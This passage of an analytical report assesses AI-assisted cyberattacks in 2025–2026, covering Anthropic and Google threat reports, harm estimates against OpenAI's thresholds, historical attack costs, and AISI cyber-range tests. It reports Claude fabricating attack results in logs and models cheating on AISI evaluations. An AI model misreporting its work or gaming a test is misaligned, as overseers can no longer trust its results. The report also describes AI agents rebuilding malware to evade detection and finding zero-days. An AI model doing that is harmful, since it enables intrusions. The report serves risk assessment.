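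In its first web summary, Anthropic said that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The company soon corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second, which agrees with the full report. People can't keep up several operations a second by hand, so the corrected figure still points to automation. But ordinary scanning software can work much faster, so the speed alone shows little about the model's skill.

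These doubts are reasons to be cautious about the attribution and about precise percentages, but none of them gives much reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign.

### What a developer can see

Anthropic can see what users ask Claude to do and what Claude does in reply, so it is well placed to report how people and the model divided the work on its platform. It acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, which leaves out anything attackers did by hand or with other companies' models. If the spies did a lot of work elsewhere, Claude's true share was below 80%, though the total share done by AI could have been higher if they used another model for some of that work.

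The logs also include Claude's account of how well the attack was going. Claude invented some of its results, so a log entry about a stolen password does not prove that anyone stole a working one. Anthropic's count of confirmed intrusions is therefore much better evidence of harm than its count of targets.

An attacker running a downloaded model on a private machine would not appear in any developer's logs. Google tracks misuse of its own Gemini models, but it also draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Anthropic and Google both have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic's espionage report argued that Claude's abilities were "crucial for cyber defense", and Google sells security services. Still, the two companies gather much of their evidence in different ways, so their findings are more credible when they agree.

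### Anthropic's cases from 2026

By September 2026, the method from the espionage campaign had spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic had investigated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, criminals and political activists who used teams of AI agents. The company chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they do not show typical misuse. This time it published technical traces for several of them.

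One group, GTG-20006, spied apparently for the Russian state. Anthropic said its attribution was consistent with public reporting that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking operation. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole drone technology, email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected again. Anthropic thought capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", change their software faster than defenders could learn to recognise it.

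Microsoft had published its own report in July 2026 on one of this group's methods, which reached guests through hotel WiFi, so the evidence for that part of the case doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs alone.

The largest thefts came from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment (GTG-50014). They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. They also got into an airline's systems, which held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 companies' accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

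A single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got inside at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, then combined stolen material with data from older breaches to build a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. The financial damage may have been small, but the people listed could face harassment or worse.

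The activist ran the campaign for a month using AI access stolen from paying customers. Some ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to their victims' AI accounts after breaking in. A developer can ban an attacker's account, but this is less effective when the attacker is using stolen access.

Another criminal, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt to access the model failed. In an earlier theft, the same criminal sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the stolen data.

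Anthropic cautioned that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also noted that how autonomously the AI acted did not determine how bad an attack was, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Automation makes attacks cheaper and lets attackers run more of them at once, but it does not in itself make any one attack more destructive.

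All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. The limited harm in these cases is weak evidence for the capability claim because the attackers weren't using the strongest models. It modestly supports the residual-risk claim, since safeguards and limited access may have kept attackers from using those models. The support is no stronger because Anthropic could have missed some misuse.

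### Google's cases from 2026

According to CyberInsider, a Google report published in September 2026 described a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, who made the remark in the title and added that AI had helped the attackers' operations. If he is right, AI use is too common to be a good indicator of how dangerous a particular attack is.

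Google reported in November that its investigators had found an exposed server holding an automated attack system and data stolen from victims. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, explains that the system took newly announced patches for popular web applications, identified the flaws they fixed, and attacked sites that had not yet installed them. Nobody had to approve the attacks. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop".

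*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that such tools give up stealth for speed. The operator wrote notes in Russian and called the system a pilot in one of them. The apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites, which are not obviously well defended. A person built the system and set its general purpose. Despite these limits, the attack ran without the human approval step that was kept in the Chinese espionage campaign.

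Other attackers have adopted AI systems designed for legitimate security testing. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of them since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other fields. According to Markovic, these systems can find and exploit simple flaws and adjust their tactics to the target's responses. Google said the intrusions still worked the same way, relying on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. The speed and number of the attacks were the harder problem for defenders.

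### Has anyone attacked with a zero-day that AI found?

The clearest sign of AI helping criminals find a zero-day came in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes several prominent criminal groups that had attack code for an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool and were planning to break into many systems at once. The flaw let an intruder with a valid username and password skip the second step of a two-step login.

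Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working attack. It cited the style of the code, which included textbook explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the code but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for help with the programming. Google also argued that language models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, a mistaken assumption in a program's logic that conventional scanners tend to miss.

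Google Threat Intelligence Group thought its discovery of the plan "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals had made mistakes that probably interfered with their use of the exploit. The exploit was real, but Google did not confirm that it had harmed anyone.

The French-speaking activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, using an exploit developed with Claude's help. Anthropic did not say whether Claude or the activist had found the flaw.

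The strongest evidence of AI discovering security flaws comes from GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates and targeted about 50 organisations. The group set up AI agents to search for flaws around the clock, even while its members were away. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own lab. A separate AI workflow aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also tried to break into the same kind of equipment at several government organisations, but Anthropic did not report that any of these attempts succeeded or used the new flaws.

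None of the three cases includes both a flaw clearly discovered by AI and a confirmed attack that exploited it. The missing evidence may not mean much, because a victim can rarely tell how an intruder learned about a flaw. Markovic also reports Google's finding that zero-day exploits reached 22 in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. One would expect such a rise if AI were helping attackers find flaws, but one month is a small sample, and the count doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI.

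### Did any campaign reach operational technology?

In the nearest case, ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an energy company and claimed that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes. Because chargers are physical equipment, this would count as modest access to operational technology. Switching enough of them on or off together might affect the local grid. Anthropic presented the remote control only as the intruders' claim and did not report that they had changed anything. Extortionists also have a reason to exaggerate.

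Anthropic and Google did not confirm that attackers controlled physical equipment in any of the other campaigns they described. The 2025 extortionist stole data from healthcare providers and emergency services, but Anthropic reported no interruption to their work. The Chinese spies targeted chemical manufacturers, but there is no indication that they reached a plant's controls. Anthropic might not know if they had, because the spies could have passed their access to another team that did not use Claude.

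### Scoring the cases

The table gives each main case a rough score from 0 to 3 in four areas:

- Damage: 0 means no confirmed harm, 1 means confirmed harm with no sign that it exceeded $1 billion, 2 means more than $1 billion, and 3 means severe harm as OpenAI defines it.
- Independence from people: 1 means that people directed the work throughout, 2 that they made the main decisions and left most of the work to AI, and 3 that nobody had to approve an attack once the system was running.
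- Novelty: 0 means mostly stolen passwords or old flaws, 1 means new attack code or tools for familiar kinds of flaw, 2 means at least one previously unknown flaw, and 3 means many zero-days in hardened systems.
- Critical infrastructure: 0 means no reported effect, 1 means stolen data or access without disruption, 2 means a brief disruption, and 3 means a long or dangerous one.

| Case | Damage | Independence from people | Novelty of the exploit | Effect on critical infrastructure |
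|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 (GTG-2002) | 1: data theft and ransom demands | 1: a criminal directed it | 0: mostly familiar ways in | 1: data taken from healthcare providers |
| Chinese espionage, 2025 (GTG-1002) | 1: a handful of intrusions | 2: people approved key steps | 1: new code, ordinary tools | 0: none reported |
| Russian espionage, 2026 (GTG-20006) | 1: email, identity records and drone technology stolen | 2: people chose each target | 1: software rebuilt to avoid detection | 0: none reported |
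| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 (GTG-50014) | 1: very large data thefts | 2: agents did nearly all of one theft | 0: mostly stolen passwords and tokens | 1: energy company entered; control of chargers only claimed |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 (GTG-10007) | 1: student and citizen records stolen | 2: research ran unattended, people handled intrusions | 2: unknown flaws confirmed in a lab | 0: none reported |
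| French-speaking activist, 2026 (GTG-50029) | 1: political data stolen and exposed | 2: one person with many agents | 2: undocumented flaw used on at least four sites | 0: none reported |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 (Google) | 0: no confirmed victims | 1: people planned the campaign; AI's exact role unclear | 2: one zero-day | 0: none reported |
| Automated attacks on websites, November 2026 (Google) | 1: data stolen from victims | 3: no approval needed | 1: new code for patched flaws | 0: none reported |

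No case scores above 1 for damage or infrastructure. The scale is coarse, and a 1 covers everything from a few stolen mailboxes to tens of millions of exposed records. Most of the companies' accounts include no estimate of financial loss, so a 1 sometimes reflects a judgement that nothing reported comes near $1 billion. The harm from espionage is especially hard to estimate. Stolen drone designs, for example, could lead to deaths in a war that nobody could trace to a particular break-in.

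Independence scores rise over time, but not steadily. The most independent system attacked ordinary websites through flaws that already had patches. The most novel attacks came from groups in which people still played a large part. A case that scored 3 for both independence and novelty would be much more worrying than any of these, because it would mean attackers could produce and use zero-days in bulk without experts.

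### Which parts of High and Critical do the cases meet?

OpenAI's thresholds apply to models, and most of these cases involved Claude, which Anthropic does not rate on OpenAI's scale, but the definitions are still useful for comparison. A campaign can show that a model and its users together had some ability, but it can't show that the model lacked an ability, since the attackers may never have needed it.

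The High level requires a model to remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. Every campaign by a lone attacker or small group is some evidence that models can do this, and the ShinyHunters thefts are the strongest evidence because agents worked through so many victims so quickly. The 2025 extortion campaign probably meets only this general part of the definition, because a person directed it and it fits OpenAI's lowest tier, which covers campaigns against several organisations using known methods.

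One way to remove the bottleneck is to automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". The Chinese espionage campaign comes close, because Claude did most of the work and the targets included major technology companies, which are surely at least reasonably hardened, but people approved the important steps. The Russian spies and the ShinyHunters affiliates also automated large parts of their operations, but people kept choosing the targets, and it is unclear how well defended many of the victims were. OpenAI's later wording is easier to meet, because a model could reach High by meaningfully assisting with complex and stealthy intrusions, as seems to have happened in both espionage campaigns.

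The other way to reach High is to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that are useful in real attacks. The automated system that Google found in November most clearly meets this criterion. It identified the flaws from their patches and attacked real websites without human approval. The Chinese-speaking group automated discovery and produced working exploits, but demonstrated them only in a lab. AI also helped with useful exploits in the cases of the French-speaking activist and the criminals' zero-day from May, but people were more closely involved.

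All eight cases fall far short of the Critical level, whose zero-day test requires working exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, with no human intervention. The Chinese-speaking group comes nearest, because its agents found unknown flaws in security software while working unsupervised. But "possible" zero-days are not functional exploits, Anthropic did not report flaws of every severity, and people set up the research and took over for the intrusions. The activist and the criminals in Google's May case each had one unknown flaw, as far as has been reported. The website attacks don't count towards this test, because patches already existed.

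No case meets the other test for Critical, which requires a model to invent and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets when given only a general goal. Anthropic said that none of the operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique, and the two from 2025 mostly used familiar ones. The website attacker that Google reported was highly automated, but its strategy of racing to exploit newly patched flaws is old.

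A campaign can therefore provide good evidence for High while causing a tiny fraction of the damage that counts as severe harm. High concerns the supply of attacks, but total harm also depends on how much damage each one does. If each campaign like the one from 2025 brought in $8.5 million in ransom, about 23,500 would be needed to reach $200 billion. If the total cost were ten times the ransom, more than 2,300 would still be needed. AI could make such numbers less implausible by cutting the labour each campaign needs, but attackers would also have to find enough vulnerable victims able to pay. A single attack that shut down power or payments across a country could do far more damage, but none of these attackers is known to have tried that.

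## How much damage cyberattacks do, before and since AI agents

Long before AI agents existed, hackers cut power to parts of Ukraine and stopped work at some of the world's largest companies. The cost of those attacks is a baseline for judging newer ones, though most of the figures are less precise than people who cite them tend to assume.

### The costliest known attacks

NotPetya is the most damaging cyberattack on record. The Russian military released this self-spreading malware in June 2017 through the servers of a small Ukrainian software firm. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no reliable way to get their files back. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* puts global losses at more than $10 billion and reports that the attackers had collected only about $10,000 in ransom by early July.

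The $10 billion figure comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The assessment's method is not public. The official White House statement, which The Cipher Brief reproduces, gives only "billions of dollars". Company accounts support roughly $2.3 billion of the total: Merck (about $870 million), FedEx ($400 million), Saint-Gobain ($384 million), Maersk ($300 million), Mondelēz ($188 million) and Reckitt Benckiser ($129 million). The other $7.7 billion would have to come from smaller victims and from Ukraine, where losses are much harder to check.

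Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET's claim that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with a $10 billion total, because the remaining 20% would be $2 billion, less than the combined losses those six foreign companies reported. ESET's figure is probably the share of infected computers rather than of financial losses.

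WannaCry had struck a month earlier. It locked files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the American and British governments blamed North Korea. Within days, Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the cost could reach $4 billion, while other early estimates were in the hundreds of millions. Britain's health department later estimated that WannaCry had cost the National Health Service £92 million, mostly for IT work after the attack.

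The figure for Change Healthcare has a clearer basis, because it comes from an earnings report by the company's owner, UnitedHealth Group. Change Healthcare handles payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers, and criminals locked its systems in February 2024. *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites the report's total impact of $3.09 billion for 2024. About $2.2 billion of that went on responding to the attack, and most of the rest was from business disruption. The total leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that could not get paid. UnitedHealth lent affected providers $9.03 billion, which gives some idea of how many organisations depended on the company, though loans are not losses.

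In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion (roughly $2.5 billion), within a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with more than 5,000 organisations affected (Wells, 2025). The estimate includes lost production, the cost of rebuilding computer systems and losses in the supply chain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'* also cites analysts who put losses at about £50 million a week. Five weeks at that rate comes to £250 million, around an eighth of the centre's figure, so estimates depend heavily on whose losses they include and over what period.

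Financial cost is a poor measure of how serious the attacks on Ukraine's power grid were. In December 2015, hackers linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A year later, software written specifically for grid equipment blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The direct costs were probably far smaller than NotPetya's, but these attacks came closer to the kind of harm people fear most, because the hackers took control of operational technology and used it to cause blackouts.

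| Attack | Estimated cost | Who made the estimate, and what it covers | Number needed to reach $200 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | White House; worldwide damage, method unpublished | 20 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Up to $4 billion | Cyence; modelled worldwide losses | 50 or more |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.09 billion | UnitedHealth; its own costs only | About 65 |
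| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre; modelled UK losses, including suppliers | About 80 |
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 and 2016 | No reliable total | None | Not comparable |

Known deaths from cyberattacks fall even further short of the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), the health economists McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients from 2016 to 2021. They counted only patients on Medicare, public insurance mainly for older people, so the total is presumably higher.

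### What $200 billion of damage would take

If NotPetya cost $10 billion, it would take 20 attacks of that size to do $200 billion of damage, roughly the minimum for severe harm. The attacks would probably have to come close together, because slow harms don't fit OpenAI's criteria well.

Governments and companies may not respond even after the first two or three attacks, judging by what happened in 2017. NotPetya spread partly through the same Windows flaw as WannaCry, about six weeks after WannaCry had made the flaw widely known and more than three months after Microsoft had issued a patch.

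A single much larger attack could also reach the figure. In *Business Blackout* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge modelled an attack that physically damaged 50 generators in the northeastern United States and left 93 million people without power. They estimated the cost to the American economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. They called the scenario improbable but technologically possible. It is much worse than the Ukrainian blackouts mainly because the attack damages equipment. A crew can close an open circuit breaker in minutes, but replacing a large generator can take many months.

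### What limited these attacks, and whether AI changes it

Most victims could rebuild. Maersk's chairman said that the shipping company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Maersk was also lucky. Wired reported that the only surviving copy of a crucial directory of users and computers was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline before NotPetya arrived. AI agents could find and destroy backups faster than human intruders do, and Anthropic's September threat report describes attackers working faster at every stage. But no model can delete a copy that isn't connected to anything, and defenders can use AI to rebuild. The ability to rebuild looks fairly robust for organisations that keep offline copies and rehearse using them.

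After a cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers drove to substations and restored it by hand. When NotPetya took Chernobyl's radiation monitoring system offline, staff took readings with handheld devices. Better hacking does little to prevent this kind of manual work. But AI might help attackers hit more sites at once than crews could reach, and a heavily automated grid may be harder to run by hand, regardless of AI's capabilities.

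The variety of software in use has also limited the damage. A self-spreading program stops when it meets a computer without the flaws or passwords it needs, and large organisations run thousands of different products. AI probably weakens this limit more than any other. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in an academic benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was "measurably changing" how fast people discover and exploit flaws in practice. Variety would hinder an attacker with working exploits for a hundred products much less than it hindered the makers of NotPetya.

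Software is also less varied than it looks, because different products often share components. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes serious flaws that AI recently helped to find in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and another in Java, which many large companies rely on.

Causing physical damage takes specialist knowledge. Joe Slowik of the industrial security firm Dragos argued in 2019 that the attackers who cut power in Kyiv for an hour in 2016 had also tried to disable protective equipment, so that restoring the power might damage the grid, but failed because of errors in their own code. AI models can provide a good deal of information about industrial equipment, which might help attackers avoid such errors. But they can't easily replace details of a particular plant or the chance to rehearse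 on the same machines. The Cyber Monitoring Centre said Jaguar Land Rover's loss could be higher than its estimated range if the attack had significantly affected operational technology. This suggests that even a five-week factory shutdown may have been mostly a problem with office computers.

AI may also leave infrastructure exposed for longer. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) notes that owners of critical infrastructure can't always fix flaws within 30 or 45 days because the software is hard to deploy. If models find those flaws in days, attackers have longer to use them. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at patching them.

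Most attackers want money or secrets. AI could matter a great deal to people who already want mass destruction but lack the skill, though it doesn't give anyone that motive. The criminals in Google's May 2026 case apparently had AI help with a zero-day, and the same help might one day go to a group with no interest in payment. An attacker's limited aims also don't always limit the damage. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the US Senate that the company had paid Change Healthcare's attackers $22 million, and the attack cost UnitedHealth about 140 times as much. An estimate of ten times the ransom, which might suit an ordinary company, can be far too low when thousands of others depend on the victim.

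### Flaws found, exploited and fixed in 2026

The clearest change since AI agents arrived is in the number of known software flaws. Security researchers give each publicly recorded flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the count for 2026 passed 100,000 in mid-November. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), from a German site for IT professionals, gives a count of 100,222 on 13 November by the security firm VulnCheck. It also gives a slightly lower count by another tracker, which had recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of what the firm was seeing to AI-assisted searching.

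VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 1,363 of the 2026 flaws, or about 1.4%, and that this share had stayed stable. The average flaw is therefore no more likely to be exploited than before, but the total number of flaws has doubled, so defenders have about twice as many exploited flaws to deal with.

The 1.4% is also likely to rise for this year's flaws. In the first half of 2026, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so attackers have had little time to exploit flaws published since September. They can move much faster when someone publishes demonstration code. The security firm CrowdStrike found that 88% of the attacks for which such code was available began within 48 hours of its release, according to KIberblick.

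So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws that AI finds for defenders. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping research more than exploitation. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them, which is under 0.5% and well below the general rate (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). This low rate may understate the danger, because many of the flaws are recent and attackers who find a flaw with AI have no reason to say so.

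Finding flaws has far outpaced fixing them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that Claude has found in open-source software, many of them through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure", and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also led with the figure of 217.

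The gap is real, but that comparison is unfair to Anthropic because most of the 37,966 findings had never reached the people who maintain the software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's numbers against Anthropic's dashboard and found that maintainers had received 5,087 reports and published fixes for 629 (about 12%), including the 217. The dashboard leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Some of the unfixed reports describe no real flaw. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

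Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. Anthropic said in October that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, because people had to check them by hand. Other researchers are also finding more of the same flaws. VulnCheck counted two such duplicates in the ledger in early September and more than 1,600 two months later. Some of that jump may reflect late record-keeping, but Anthropic also reports a rising rate of rediscovery. From January 2027 it will generally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw it has reported, because it no longer believes such a flaw will stay private for months. If a defender's model can find a flaw, an attacker's model may find it too, so a longer list of unfixed flaws suggests greater exposure to attack.

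Bug counts are only a rough measure of risk. *Bug count sounds impressive... but means little* (Wilson, 2026) notes that single software updates have recently fixed up to 1,000 bugs, and argues that such counts are of little use to defenders because some bugs are much easier to exploit than others. A bug's importance also depends on how widely the software is used, so one flaw in a product that every hospital uses could matter more than ten thousand in abandoned programs.

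Zero-day counts avoid part of this problem because they include only flaws that attackers have used. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In August 2026 alone, Google counted 22, compared with an average of about seven a month over those three years.

### Ransom payments and insured losses

Ransomware payments provide a useful baseline from before the AI-assisted campaigns. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024. Even the higher total is less than 1% of $200 billion. Chainalysis attributed the drop to police action and to victims refusing to pay. Payments can therefore fall while attackers become more capable, so changes in ransom income are poor evidence of how much AI is helping them.

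Insured losses have a different weakness because they depend on who bought cover. Property Claim Services, which compiles loss estimates for insurers, put the insured cost of NotPetya at about $3 billion, less than a third of the White House figure. Jaguar Land Rover reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked. If that is right, the costliest cyberattack in British history would add little to a total of cyber insurance claims.

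### The November 2026 outages

A run of failures in November 2026 showed how easily people can blame attackers for damage they did not do. On 11 November Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Payments at JPMorgan Chase ran late on 16 November. The next day Apple and the hotel company Marriott had problems with their online services, and the National Security Agency lost an internal network for classified messages.

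Grantham-Philips and colleagues found a separate and fairly ordinary explanation for most of the failures, despite the conspiracy theories that filled social media. Microsoft blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI agents had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

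For now, these outages should not count toward the total for AI-assisted attacks. The explanations given for them are specific, and counting them as cyberattacks would require positive evidence. The explanations could be wrong, since companies may prefer to admit to a bug than to a break-in, and investigators sometimes find intruders months later.

AI played an indirect part in at least one of them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the NSA's systems had failed to come back up after staff installed patches for the PHP flaws. AI had helped find those flaws, so the outage was arguably a side effect of AI-assisted defence. The NSA itself cited "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account.

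One real attack made the news that month. A person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system used to analyse public information. The source said that no classified information was involved, and it was unclear who was responsible. The most disruptive events that month had no known attacker. The CIA intrusion caused no reported disruption, and there is no public evidence that the intruder used AI.

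### A rare disaster would barely show in yearly totals

Totals are useful for tracking trends in ordinary harm. If the number of exploited flaws and zero-days and the cost of repairs keep rising for several years, AI will be a likely cause, though researchers would still have to separate its effect from the effects of better record-keeping and the growing amount of software in use.

Yearly loss totals provide very little evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose AI added a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $200 billion. The expected cost would be $2 billion a year, less than the estimated loss from the one attack on Jaguar Land Rover. In a typical year the attack would not happen, and total losses would be the same as if AI had added no such risk.

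A doubling of ordinary attacks also doesn't imply that the chance of an extreme one has doubled. Most of the extra attacks may hit badly defended websites, which have little bearing on whether anyone can destroy a generator. The two risks are somewhat connected, because more attackers with powerful tools means more chances for one of them to lose control of an attack. NotPetya, for example, did most of its known corporate damage far outside Ukraine, the country Russia was trying to hurt. But estimating the risk of something like the Lloyd's blackout requires knowing how well a model can get into a hardened network and then operate the equipment behind it.

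## What independent tests show models can do

Controlled tests can answer that question more directly than damage figures, because the testers choose the target and can watch everything the model does. Two of the main testers are the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, and Irregular, a security company. Both depend on AI developers for access. AISI can switch off a model's cyber safeguards because developers trust it as a testing partner, and Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. Their tests are independent in that someone other than the developer ran them.

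### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The simplest tests are puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a small system, and the model has to find a weakness that lets it retrieve the text. These puzzles are easy to repeat and mark. No model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

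But a puzzle tests one skill at a time and is known to have a solution. A real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many computers, over days or weeks. A model could be excellent at each step and still fail to keep track of the whole operation.

Cyber ranges test whether a model can keep a long attack going. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained some access to the network, so they don't test getting in. AISI also built a vulnerable path into its early ranges for the model to find. Those ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

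Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model a goal that testers can verify, using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Of these designs, it is the best test of whether a model can discover zero-days. It leaves out most of what surrounds a product in a real organisation, such as other layers of protection and people who might notice an attack. Someone who can break a database program on a test machine still has to reach a company's copy of it.

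Most of these scores are better treated as minimums, because testers cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its early ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap.

Cheating, by contrast, may make a score overstate a model's skill at hacking, because the model can reach the goal through a shortcut that the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Careful testers therefore read the records of each attempt as well as counting successes.

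### From a weak network to a strong one

AISI's best-known early range is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at first, and in 3 of 10 in results AISI published in May.

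*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. The finding that a model could finish at all is more important than the improvement from three to six, which could easily be luck. A model that succeeded 45% of the time would finish three or fewer attempts in about a quarter of such tests, and six or more in another quarter.

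AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. The network had stronger security controls and followed many recommended practices, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way to break in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as "threat-modelled", meaning the designers worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed.

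On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had beaten the range the first time it tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that OpenAI had rated High but not Critical, failed every time. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

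The attacks were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is probably above 78%, because a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But AISI ran all 12 attempts against this one network. The results are good evidence that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy and much weaker evidence about how many other well-built networks it could break into, since Zero Energy may have had an unusual weakness that its designers missed.

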